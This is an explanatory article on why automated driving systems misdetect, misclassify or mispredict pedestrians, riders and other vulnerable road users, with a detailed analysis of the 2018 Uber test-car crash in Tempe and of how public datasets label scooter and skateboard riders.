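# How self-driving cars fail to perceive distracted or unusual road users

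## How a self-driving car finds people and guesses where they will go

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. The computer is part of an automated driving system (ADS), which the standards body SAE International defines as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (quoted in Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022). A driverless ADS does this within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, with no person ready to take over.

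Road safety researchers use the term "vulnerable road users" for people who have no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. A self-driving car has to notice each person, work out what kind of road user they are, estimate where they will go next, and pick a speed that leaves room for error.

### From sensor to brake

Most driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points, each at a measured distance. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust.

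Range and field of view trade off against each other. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an Uber test car whose lidar reached just over 100 metres in every direction. The car's radar reached 180 metres across a 20-degree wedge, but only 65 metres across a 90-degree one. Newer hardware is sharper, and Waymo's sixth-generation car has 17-megapixel cameras, short-range lidars that measure distances at centimetre scale near pedestrians and cyclists, and microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2026).

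This data is easiest to follow through Autoware, an open-source driving system whose documentation describes what each step passes to the next. For example, a woman might be walking at 1.4 metres per second, 40 metres ahead of the car.

The software first detects that something is there and where it is. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a neural network that divides the lidar point cloud into 32-centimetre cells and searches a square extending 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. An optional second network covers a smaller area with 16-centimetre cells, because small objects such as pedestrians show up better on a finer grid. For the woman, the output is a position, heading, shape, class and confidence score. The software also removes ground points and groups the rest into clusters, so it can detect obstacles it cannot classify.

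The second step, classification, assigns the class. In Autoware, this happens inside the same network. Autoware's *Perception component design* has a fixed list of twelve classes, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". The woman in our example fits the pedestrian class. The list has no class for wheelchair users or skateboarders, so the software has to assign them one of the existing classes.

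A single detection contains no history, so the next step is tracking. The tracker predicts where each object it is already following will be at the time of the new data, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched objects and drops any it has not matched recently. The woman now has an identity number and a velocity, which the tracker sends out ten times a second. Between two of these updates she moves 14 centimetres, and a car doing 25 mph moves 1.1 metres. If one detector misses her briefly, the tracker can keep estimating her position from her last known motion.

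Path prediction uses that motion to estimate where each person will go. An earlier version of Autoware, described in the *map_based_prediction* documentation, assumed that people would move in a straight line at constant speed, except near a crosswalk. If a pedestrian was moving towards the crosswalk or had stopped beside it, the software assumed that she meant to cross and added a path to the far side. For someone standing still in the middle of the road, it produced two paths, one to each side, because it could not determine from the data which way she would go. Autoware 2.0.0 also supports a prediction model that learns from data.

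The last stage before braking is the planner, which chooses the car's speed and path. Its input describes the woman as a moving object with one or more possible paths, each with a probability. If one of those paths crosses the car's, the planner can slow the car or steer around her. Autoware also gives its planner the unnamed obstacle points and a map of blind spots, from which objects can "jump out".

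### Where the chain can fail

An ADS can go wrong about a person in five ways.

1. *Missed.* The system never registers the person. Something may block the sensors' view, which engineers call occlusion, or the detector's score for the person may fall below its cut-off.
2. *Wrong type.* The system registers an object in the right place but files the person under vehicle, bicycle or unknown, and the prediction step applies the wrong rules of movement.
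3. *Lost between frames.* The tracker fails to link a person in one set of sensor data to the same person in the next, and the speed and direction it had built up disappear.
4. *Wrong path.* Position, type and track are all correct, and the person goes somewhere the system did not predict.
5. *Too fast for the uncertainty.* The prediction was reasonable given what the sensors could measure, but the car was travelling too fast to cope if it turned out wrong.

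One failure can cause another. According to *UnsDrive* (2026), a paper on driving in unstructured scenes, errors tend to accumulate in systems built as a chain of separate modules. This happened in the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB found that whenever the car's software reclassified her, it also discarded her tracking history.

Deciding whether a car predicted the wrong path or drove too fast takes some judgement. Nobody can predict exactly when a child will run into the road. Sensor data alone can't settle whether the car should have passed a row of parked cars more slowly, because that depends on what a careful driver allows for.

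Distracted people and unusual people tend to run into different parts of this list. A distracted road user is someone whose attention is elsewhere, on a phone for instance. He may look like any other pedestrian, and the car may detect, classify and track him perfectly. The danger comes if the system counts on him to notice the car and wait at the kerb, and he walks on. (The old Autoware rule counted on nothing of the kind. It extended his current motion in a straight line, which is safe enough if he keeps walking and useless if he suddenly turns.)

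An unusual road user looks or moves unlike the examples from which the system learned. A person lying on the road is not shaped like a typical pedestrian. Someone rolling backwards in a wheelchair has an unusual shape and direction of travel, so the system may fail to detect them, classify them or predict their path. A road user can also be both distracted and unusual, such as a teenager reading messages while riding an electric skateboard. Such cases belong to the "long tail", the many situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the range of possible situations as effectively unbounded, which makes it impractical to write a rule for each.

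How often a detector misses people depends partly on how many false alarms its makers will accept. Suppose there are ten pedestrians on a street and the detector raises twelve alarms, nine for real people and three for a post, a bin and a reflection. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 9/12, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real people it finds, is 9/10, or 90%. If the makers raise the score an object needs to count as a person, the detector may drop the three false alarms but also miss two of the people it had found. Precision then rises to 100% and recall falls to 70%. Poor precision makes a car brake for nothing, which can get it hit from behind, while poor recall means it drives at people it has not detected.

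Somebody has to pick that cut-off. The lidar network in Autoware keeps objects that score at least 0.35, and one of its camera-only networks keeps those above 0.2. Autoware's design had planned a strict threshold for camera-only detection to hold down false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one. (Scores from two different networks need not share a scale, so the lower number does not by itself prove that the camera network raises more false alarms.)

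A good average can also hide a bad result for a small group. If a detector finds 970 of 980 pedestrians on foot and 10 of 20 in wheelchairs, its overall recall is 98%, but its recall for wheelchair users is 50%. A detector that misses an ordinary pedestrian in one frame out of ten, purely at random, would miss her in three consecutive frames only once in a thousand times. Extra frames help less when a person's outline causes the miss, because the outline barely changes from one frame to the next and the detector will probably miss the person again.

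### Speed and stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 25 mph, v is 11.2 metres per second. This example uses a round figure of one second for t and 7 metres per second squared for a, which the NTSB gives as the hardest automatic braking that the Uber test system allowed. The car covers 11.2 metres before it starts to brake and another 8.9 while braking, about 20 metres in all. Local police calculated that the same car could have averaged 0.92 g on that road, roughly 9 metres per second squared. Braking that hard would save only two metres, because the car covers more than half of the total distance before it starts to brake. The formula slightly underestimates the stopping distance because it assumes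 that the brakes reach full force instantly.

If the car misses a person at first or briefly loses track of her, t in this formula increases. At 25 mph, the car travels another 5.6 metres for each half-second of delay.

Speed matters more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 mph, on the same assumptions, the car stops in about 10 metres. If someone steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, a car doing 15 mph stops in time, but one doing 25 mph travels 11.2 metres before it begins to brake and hits the person at nearly 24 mph. This is the fifth kind of failure, which can happen even when the detector works perfectly, and the remedy is to slow down before anyone appears.

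### Systems that merge the steps

Engineers built the classic automated driving system (ADS) from separate modules, so when something goes wrong, they can inspect what each module passed on. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may be optimized for a detection score that has little to do with good driving, while the planner works from a delayed and simplified summary that leaves out information the sensors captured.

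The alternative is "end-to-end" learning, in which developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving decision together. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end methods that omit perception and prediction from those that still learn object detection as a side task. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as a single neural network running from the cameras to the controls. They say that large models of this kind respond appropriately to unusual pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to. They add that a model that has only copied human drivers can struggle with rare cases because it has few examples to copy. They describe a second round of training on such cases, partly in simulation.

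Waymo uses separate networks but trains them together. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A second, which handles images and language, interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path, which separate software then checks. Training the networks together means that an error in the final path can be used to correct the network that finds objects. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) still lists objects and predictions for other road users among the model's outputs.

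So the term "end-to-end" is less informative about a car than it seems. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov describes end-to-end as a way of training, which is compatible with having modules. The same article suggests that Tesla and its British rival Wayve may play down how modular their systems are. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because any developer needs some way to test the parts.

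A single network can still make all five mistakes, but how easily an investigator can tell which one it made depends on what the system records. If it records the objects it detects, the investigator can check whether the pedestrian was among them. If it outputs only a steering angle and a speed, the record may show only that the car failed to slow down, whether the network missed the person or wrongly predicted where they would go.

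### Driverless cars and driver assistance

Many ordinary cars also detect pedestrians, and much of the published testing is of these cars, which still have a human driver. Their most familiar feature is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not prevented it. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) reports that pedestrian AEB usually predicts one to two seconds ahead, typically with simple models of motion. More advanced products steer, brake and change lanes across a whole city trip, but the driver has to watch throughout and step in when needed. Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless system at SAE's Level 4 as doing the entire driving task without relying on immediate human intervention.

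This limits what a test of one can show about the other. If an AEB system fails to brake for a dummy in unusual clothing, a robotaxi with lidar might have slowed much earlier, because AEB acts only at the last second and often has fewer sensors. Likewise, a good record for Waymo's cars is weak evidence about a family car that has only cameras.

The two kinds of system are not always easy to tell apart. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which began in June 2025, relies on cameras alone and uses the same family of software as the company's supervised product, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, so findings about one may well apply to the other. Waymo disputes that the first kind of system develops naturally into the second. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls this route a "false summit", though Waymo competes with Tesla and is not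 a neutral judge. Test cars are also hard to classify, because they run an ADS but have a human operator in the driver's seat as the last safeguard.

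## A woman pushing a bicycle: the fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the Volvo with an automated driving system (ADS) that was still under development, and had put an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

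Uber changed the software within the year, so the details apply to one company's test system in 2018, not to today's robotaxis. The case is still useful because the NTSB obtained a log of what the software had computed at each moment, and such a record exists for few other crashes.

The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The speed limit was 45 mph, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Herzberg came from the median, on the car's left, and had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes, the left through lane, and then the right-hand lane, where the car was.

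### The record, second by second

The ADS could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. For Herzberg the log contains these entries:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
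| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when the label held |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

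The ADS detected Herzberg, so this crash was not an example of the first of the five ways an ADS can go wrong about a person. The radar picked her up from about 107 metres away, when she was only three metres out from the median kerb. The lidar followed 0.4 seconds later at roughly 100 metres, close to the limit of its range. The ADS reported no sensor faults during the trip and kept tracking an object in her position until the impact.

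Darkness did not prevent the car's lidar and radar from detecting the woman, but it did affect the video. In the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes. She wore a dark coat, and none of the bicycle's reflectors faced the car. The street was brighter than it looks in the recording. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same Volvo at 5 mph could make out a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle at the median, from 637 feet away.

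So the software had more than five seconds' notice that something was there. In all that time it never labelled her a pedestrian.

### Why each new label did damage

ATG's software predicted an object's path using the object's previously recorded locations, called its tracking history, and a goal that the software assigned based on the object's type and location. For instance, it normally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

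Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the object's history and treated it as new. It couldn't calculate a new object's velocity, because that takes at least two positions. So at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, and after each label change in between, it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was.

The woman was walking steadily. The left through lane is 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide. She had just entered it 3.9 seconds before impact and had begun to leave it for the car's lane by 1.5 seconds before impact, so she was moving at about 1.7 metres per second. A program that extended this motion in a straight line, like the old Autoware rule for pedestrians, would have predicted almost four seconds ahead that she would be in the middle of the car's lane when the car arrived.

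The label "other" did harm of its own. These objects got no goal, since the software had no idea what they were and so no idea where such a thing would want to go. It treated their current position as fixed, and did not count them as obstacles unless that position lay directly in the car's path. This is a strange way to handle ignorance. An unknown object on a road may well be moving, and the sensors can measure how it moves without any name for it. (Later methods for unnamed objects start from there.)

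When a label lasted for a moment, the software could calculate Herzberg's velocity, but it assumed the wrong goal. When it classified her as a vehicle, it predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, parallel to the car. It made the same prediction when it kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 2.5 seconds before impact. That label was partly right because she had a bicycle, but people usually ride bicycles along a lane, and she was pushing hers across it.

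The label "pedestrian" might have saved Herzberg. The software gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere they had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict a crossing from their observed velocity if it classified them as pedestrians without a break. Herzberg's label changed so often that this condition was hard to meet.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, and the main accident report, the software did not label her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. This doesn't quite fit the rest of the account, in which the software could correctly label pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them a goal. The crosswalk rule explains why the software had not predicted a path across the road for her. The wrong labels seem more likely to have come from the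 awkward shape of a person seen side-on behind a bicycle, but neither document describes the classifier closely enough to settle this.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software had just changed her label back to "other". It treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, into the space the car needed. The plan stayed valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds, the software labeled her a "bicycle" again and placed her fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her.

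### One second without brakes

A separate set of rules determined what happened next. ATG defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. A jerk limit of 5 m/s³ lets deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second.

When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay ATG called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take control. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

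If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could prevent the crash. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the collision.

In a real emergency, these rules almost guaranteed that the software would choose the gentle slowdown. An emergency, by definition, already required harder braking than the limits allowed. After the one-second wait, the car would be some 19 metres closer and would have to brake harder still, unless the person had moved away or the software had revised its estimate. In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software sounded the alert and chose the gentle slowdown. It is unclear from the log whether the slowdown had begun when the operator grabbed the wheel.

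ATG told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might set off violent and needless braking. The worry had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, ATG's cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. (The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so the figure is only suggestive.)

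The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. It objected to combining the suppression with a rule that the car would not brake just to make a crash less harmful, because together they removed protection the car could have provided.

### How late the car could have braked

Adding up the logged speeds backwards from the impact gives an estimate of how far the car still had to travel: about 42 metres at 2.2 seconds before impact, 28 metres at 1.5 seconds and 22 metres at 1.2 seconds.

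Suppose first that the brakes could reach 7 m/s² at once. From 43.8 mph, or 19.6 metres per second, the braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 19.6²/(2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

The car could have started braking as late as 1.5 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. That was when the software first placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her.

The limit on jerk pushes this point back. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Starting from 19.8 metres per second, the car loses only ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 metres per second in that time, and covers

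19.8 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25 metres.

The car would then have needed another 16 metres to stop from its remaining speed of 14.9 metres per second. The total is about 41 metres, so under ATG's limits the car had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. At that moment the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

By 1.2 seconds, then, the limits had already ruled out a stop. Even without the one-second delay, braking that built up at 5 m/s³ would have taken off just

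½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 mph, leaving an impact at about 35 mph. The true figure might have been a couple of miles per hour lower, because the car was already slowing gently for a planned right turn. That turn is also why it hit her at 39 mph and not at 43. In the 0.2 seconds that remained after the delay, the same formula gives a loss of 0.1 metres per second, which is next to nothing.

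The limits came from the software, not the brakes. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s² when it was 1.2 seconds from impact, it would have hit Herzberg at 17 or 18 mph. At 0.92 g, the deceleration local police calculated for that road, it could in theory have stopped in just under 21 of the 22 metres it had left. But brakes take a moment to engage, and with a lag of 0.2 seconds the car would have hit her at about 14 mph, assuming she was still in the way.

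A simulation by Volvo provides some outside evidence for these calculations. The car's factory-fitted AEB switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its AEB would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. It would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

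Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

In Volvo's simulation, the automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The larger difference was that the AEB braked hard, while Uber's system waited. Uber's system was far more elaborate than the basic safety feature it had replaced, but it was worse at emergency braking.

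### Herzberg's attention

There is little evidence that Herzberg was distracted. Investigators found no sign that she was using a phone, and the video shows her looking over her right shoulder towards the car about one second before the impact. The car's headlights would have been visible to her from the time its radar first detected her.

The NTSB put more weight on drugs. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that, in its view, strongly indicated impairment. It concluded that her decision to cross in front of an approaching car was "possibly due to diminished perception and judgment". It could not tell whether she failed to notice the car, misjudged its speed, or expected it to brake for her, which would have been reasonable to expect of most drivers.

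She was also crossing illegally. Four signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, but the median also had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the pattern with rocks after the crash.

A pedestrian like her was still foreseeable. The bicycle beside her made her unusual for the classifier, but she was a fairly ordinary pedestrian to anyone who knew the street. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers while testing, and their training included dummies that stepped out in front of the car. The company had prepared its employees for people crossing away from crosswalks but had not designed its software to account for them.

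### The operator and the company

Investigators could clearly identify only the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as distracted. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

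According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. This is probably an underestimate. The board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time available, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same point, so the operator could have started braking hard about a second later than the board's figures imply.

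The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It named Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as factors. The board included the software's mistakes in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause.

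The board based this ranking on the view that a system under development will fail and that everyone involved should expect it to. Safety then depends on whether something else catches the failure. Uber had relied almost entirely on the operator's attention to make up for the missing crossing goal, the suppressed braking and the disabled AEB.

People are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. The NTSB cites decades of research on "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking such machines, which gets worse as the machines improve. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. On her first lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

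Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017 two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 its checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the failures of both the automated driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem".

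The courts considered only the operator's role in the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR.

### Uber's repairs and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed on 20 December 2018, it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and used them along with the label to predict a path. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression, and the car would brake in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach a deceleration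 of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. It also moved its own radars to another frequency and left Volvo's AEB on.

The repairs to the prediction step depended on each other. If Uber had kept the history but still treated every "other" object as stationary, the software would have predicted that Herzberg was not moving each time it went back to that label.

To test the changes, Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. The NTSB reports Uber's finding that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, and Uber concluded that the car would not have hit her.

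This is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to prevent the crash, since the new software worked from the same data. It is much weaker evidence that the new system was safe. Uber ran the test itself, on the case its engineers had most reason to get right. The September version also contained other changes, some of them planned before the crash, so it is unclear which ones mattered. And because the new classifier got the label right, the rerun didn't test how the software would handle a person it kept mislabelling, which was the original problem.

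Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased after it removed the suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at that speed has far less need for sudden hard braking, so the finding is weak evidence on whether the earlier worry about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

### What became of the programme

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. In Pittsburgh it went back to two people per car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department. The NTSB welcomed these changes but noted that the full safety management system Uber had promised would take until about 2024.

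In December 2020, the self-driving technology company Aurora announced that it was buying Uber's self-driving division, ATG, and that Uber would invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the arrangement (Aurora, 2020). The deal valued ATG at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). Aurora chose to prioritise trucks over passenger cars, and in July 2026 it launched its second generation of driverless trucks, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

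Investigations as thorough as this one are still rare. The NTSB's list *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, contains only two completed cases, the Tempe crash and a 2017 crash involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

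## Skateboard and scooter riders who look like pedestrians

People on scooters and skateboards stand upright and have roughly the outline of someone walking, so a detector can easily classify them as pedestrians. This is nearly the opposite of the error Uber's software made when it classified a pedestrian with a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Scooter and skateboard riders can travel as fast as cyclists and turn suddenly. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, give a top speed of 45 km/h for e-scooter riders, about nine times walking pace.

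Classifying a rider as a pedestrian is a milder mistake than the ones in Tempe, because the car has at least detected a person in the right place. It may still mispredict how soon that person could be in front of it.

### Five metres from the lane

Suppose someone is 5 metres from the edge of a car's lane and heading straight towards it. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the person reaches the lane in 5/1.4 = 3.6 seconds. On a scooter at 5 metres per second, which is well below the scooter's top speed, the person gets there in 1 second.

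If the car and the person would reach the same spot at the same moment, the car is 40 metres from that spot in the walker's case and 11 metres in the rider's. The car needs about 20 metres to stop, including the distance it travels in the one second before its brakes act. It can therefore track the walker for another 1.8 seconds and still stop in time, but with the rider it reaches the spot just as its brakes begin to act.

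A tracker can measure speed without any label, which ought to solve much of the problem. But the measurement takes time. Say each position can be off by up to 20 centimetres. Two positions a tenth of a second apart then give a speed that may be wrong by 4 metres per second, which is useless for telling a rider from a walker. Over half a second the possible error shrinks to 0.8 metres per second, which is good enough, but by then the rider has covered half of the five metres. (A real tracker combines all the positions in between and does better than this worst case.)

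Usually the car has already tracked the rider for several seconds, so it has a good estimate of their speed. Whether it labels them a pedestrian or a rider matters more when past motion is missing or misleading. A rider may come out from behind a van, or stand at the kerb with one foot on the scooter. A rider may also travel alongside the road, 2 metres from the car's lane, and then turn into it. A straight-line prediction never puts that person in the lane, but after a sharp turn they reach it in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for someone on foot.

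A system that has recognised a scooter can slow down early in case the rider starts fast or turns suddenly. The *MicroVision* paper (Rasch and Pai, 2026), which presents a collection of labelled street images, cites field research showing that pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders differ in speed, route choice and braking distance.

A wrong label could also disrupt tracking. Between two tracker updates, a rider at 5 metres per second moves half a metre, while a walker moves 14 centimetres. If the software searches for a "pedestrian" only within walking range of the last position, it may fail to match the new detection to the existing track and start a new one with no speed history. It is unknown whether any current robotaxi has such a rule, but Uber's software lost Herzberg's tracking history in a similar way.

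### What datasets call a rider

A detector learns its categories from images or lidar scans that people have labelled by hand. Companies keep most of their training data private, so public datasets are the best available guide to how the field has categorised riders.

COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has 80 object classes, including "person". *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) reports that a detector trained on COCO labels e-scooter riders as persons. Such a detector can learn to find riders but not to distinguish them from people on foot. COCO also has a class for skateboards, but it covers only the board itself, so another program would have to determine whether a person is riding the board or carrying it.

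The Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo released for researchers, comes from cars with lidar and cameras. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper that introduced it, Waymo's annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the lidar data. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints the rules they followed. Anyone riding a kick scooter, electric scooter, Segway or skateboard counts as a pedestrian, and one box encloses both the rider and the device. Someone riding a bicycle counts as a cyclist. (Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and the box leaves the bicycle out, so these rules would have given Herzberg the label that Uber's software never gave her.)

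A detector trained on these labels learns to classify skateboarders as pedestrians, and its makers would count that as correct. Each object keeps the same identity number from frame to frame, so a prediction model can still learn that some "pedestrians" travel at 5 metres per second and behave differently from the rest. But it gets no label that would help with a rider who is standing still. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* also found that the labels often break the labelling rules.

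Waymo also offers finer labels, in 28 categories, for 100,000 of its camera images. The categories include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not people on scooters or skateboards. None of this shows how the software in Waymo's cars classifies riders. The company may well use finer categories internally, and its engineers have written that the car needs to distinguish riders from people walking.

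The nuScenes dataset comes closest to having a label for riders. One of its 23 classes, "personal mobility", covers small devices such as scooters and skateboards together with the people on them, but it has few examples. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's contents, lists 395 boxes in this class and 208,240 for adult pedestrians, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The number of different riders is smaller than 395 because the same person gets a new box in every labelled frame.

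Most researchers who use nuScenes never train on even its 395 personal mobility boxes. *nuScenes* (2019) explains that the standard detection test scores only ten of the 23 classes. Personal mobility is not one of them, and the test doesn't fold it into "pedestrian" either. Ordinary training treats anything without a label as background, so training for this test makes a detector more likely to ignore scooter riders, though the effect is probably weak with so few boxes.

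In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) put the rare classes back and retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including personal mobility. They have since extended the comparison to detectors published in 2026. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall across all score cut-offs. A detection counted only if it had the right label and lay within a set distance of the true position, with limits ranging from half a metre to four metres.

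| Detector | Sensors | Personal mobility | Adult pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 0.1 | 86.3 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 0.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepInteraction | Both | 2.5 | 85.9 |
| CMT | Both | 4.1 | 87.7 |
| Late fusion | Both | 42.3 | 89.2 |

The lidar detector's score of 0.1 probably means that it found most riders but mislabeled them. CenterPoint had a recall of 95.5% across the family of pedestrian classes when any label in the family counted as correct. Rare classes were most often mistaken for the most common class in their family, which for people was "adult". Recall for riders alone could be lower.

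The last row of the table shows the method that Ma and colleagues propose. It runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image, and matches boxes that overlap. If matched boxes have different labels, the method keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label. This suits riders, because a few dozen lidar points may give a good position but show almost nothing of a scooter. If the labels are the same, the method combines the two scores. It discards camera detections that have no lidar match and lowers the scores of lidar detections that have no camera match.

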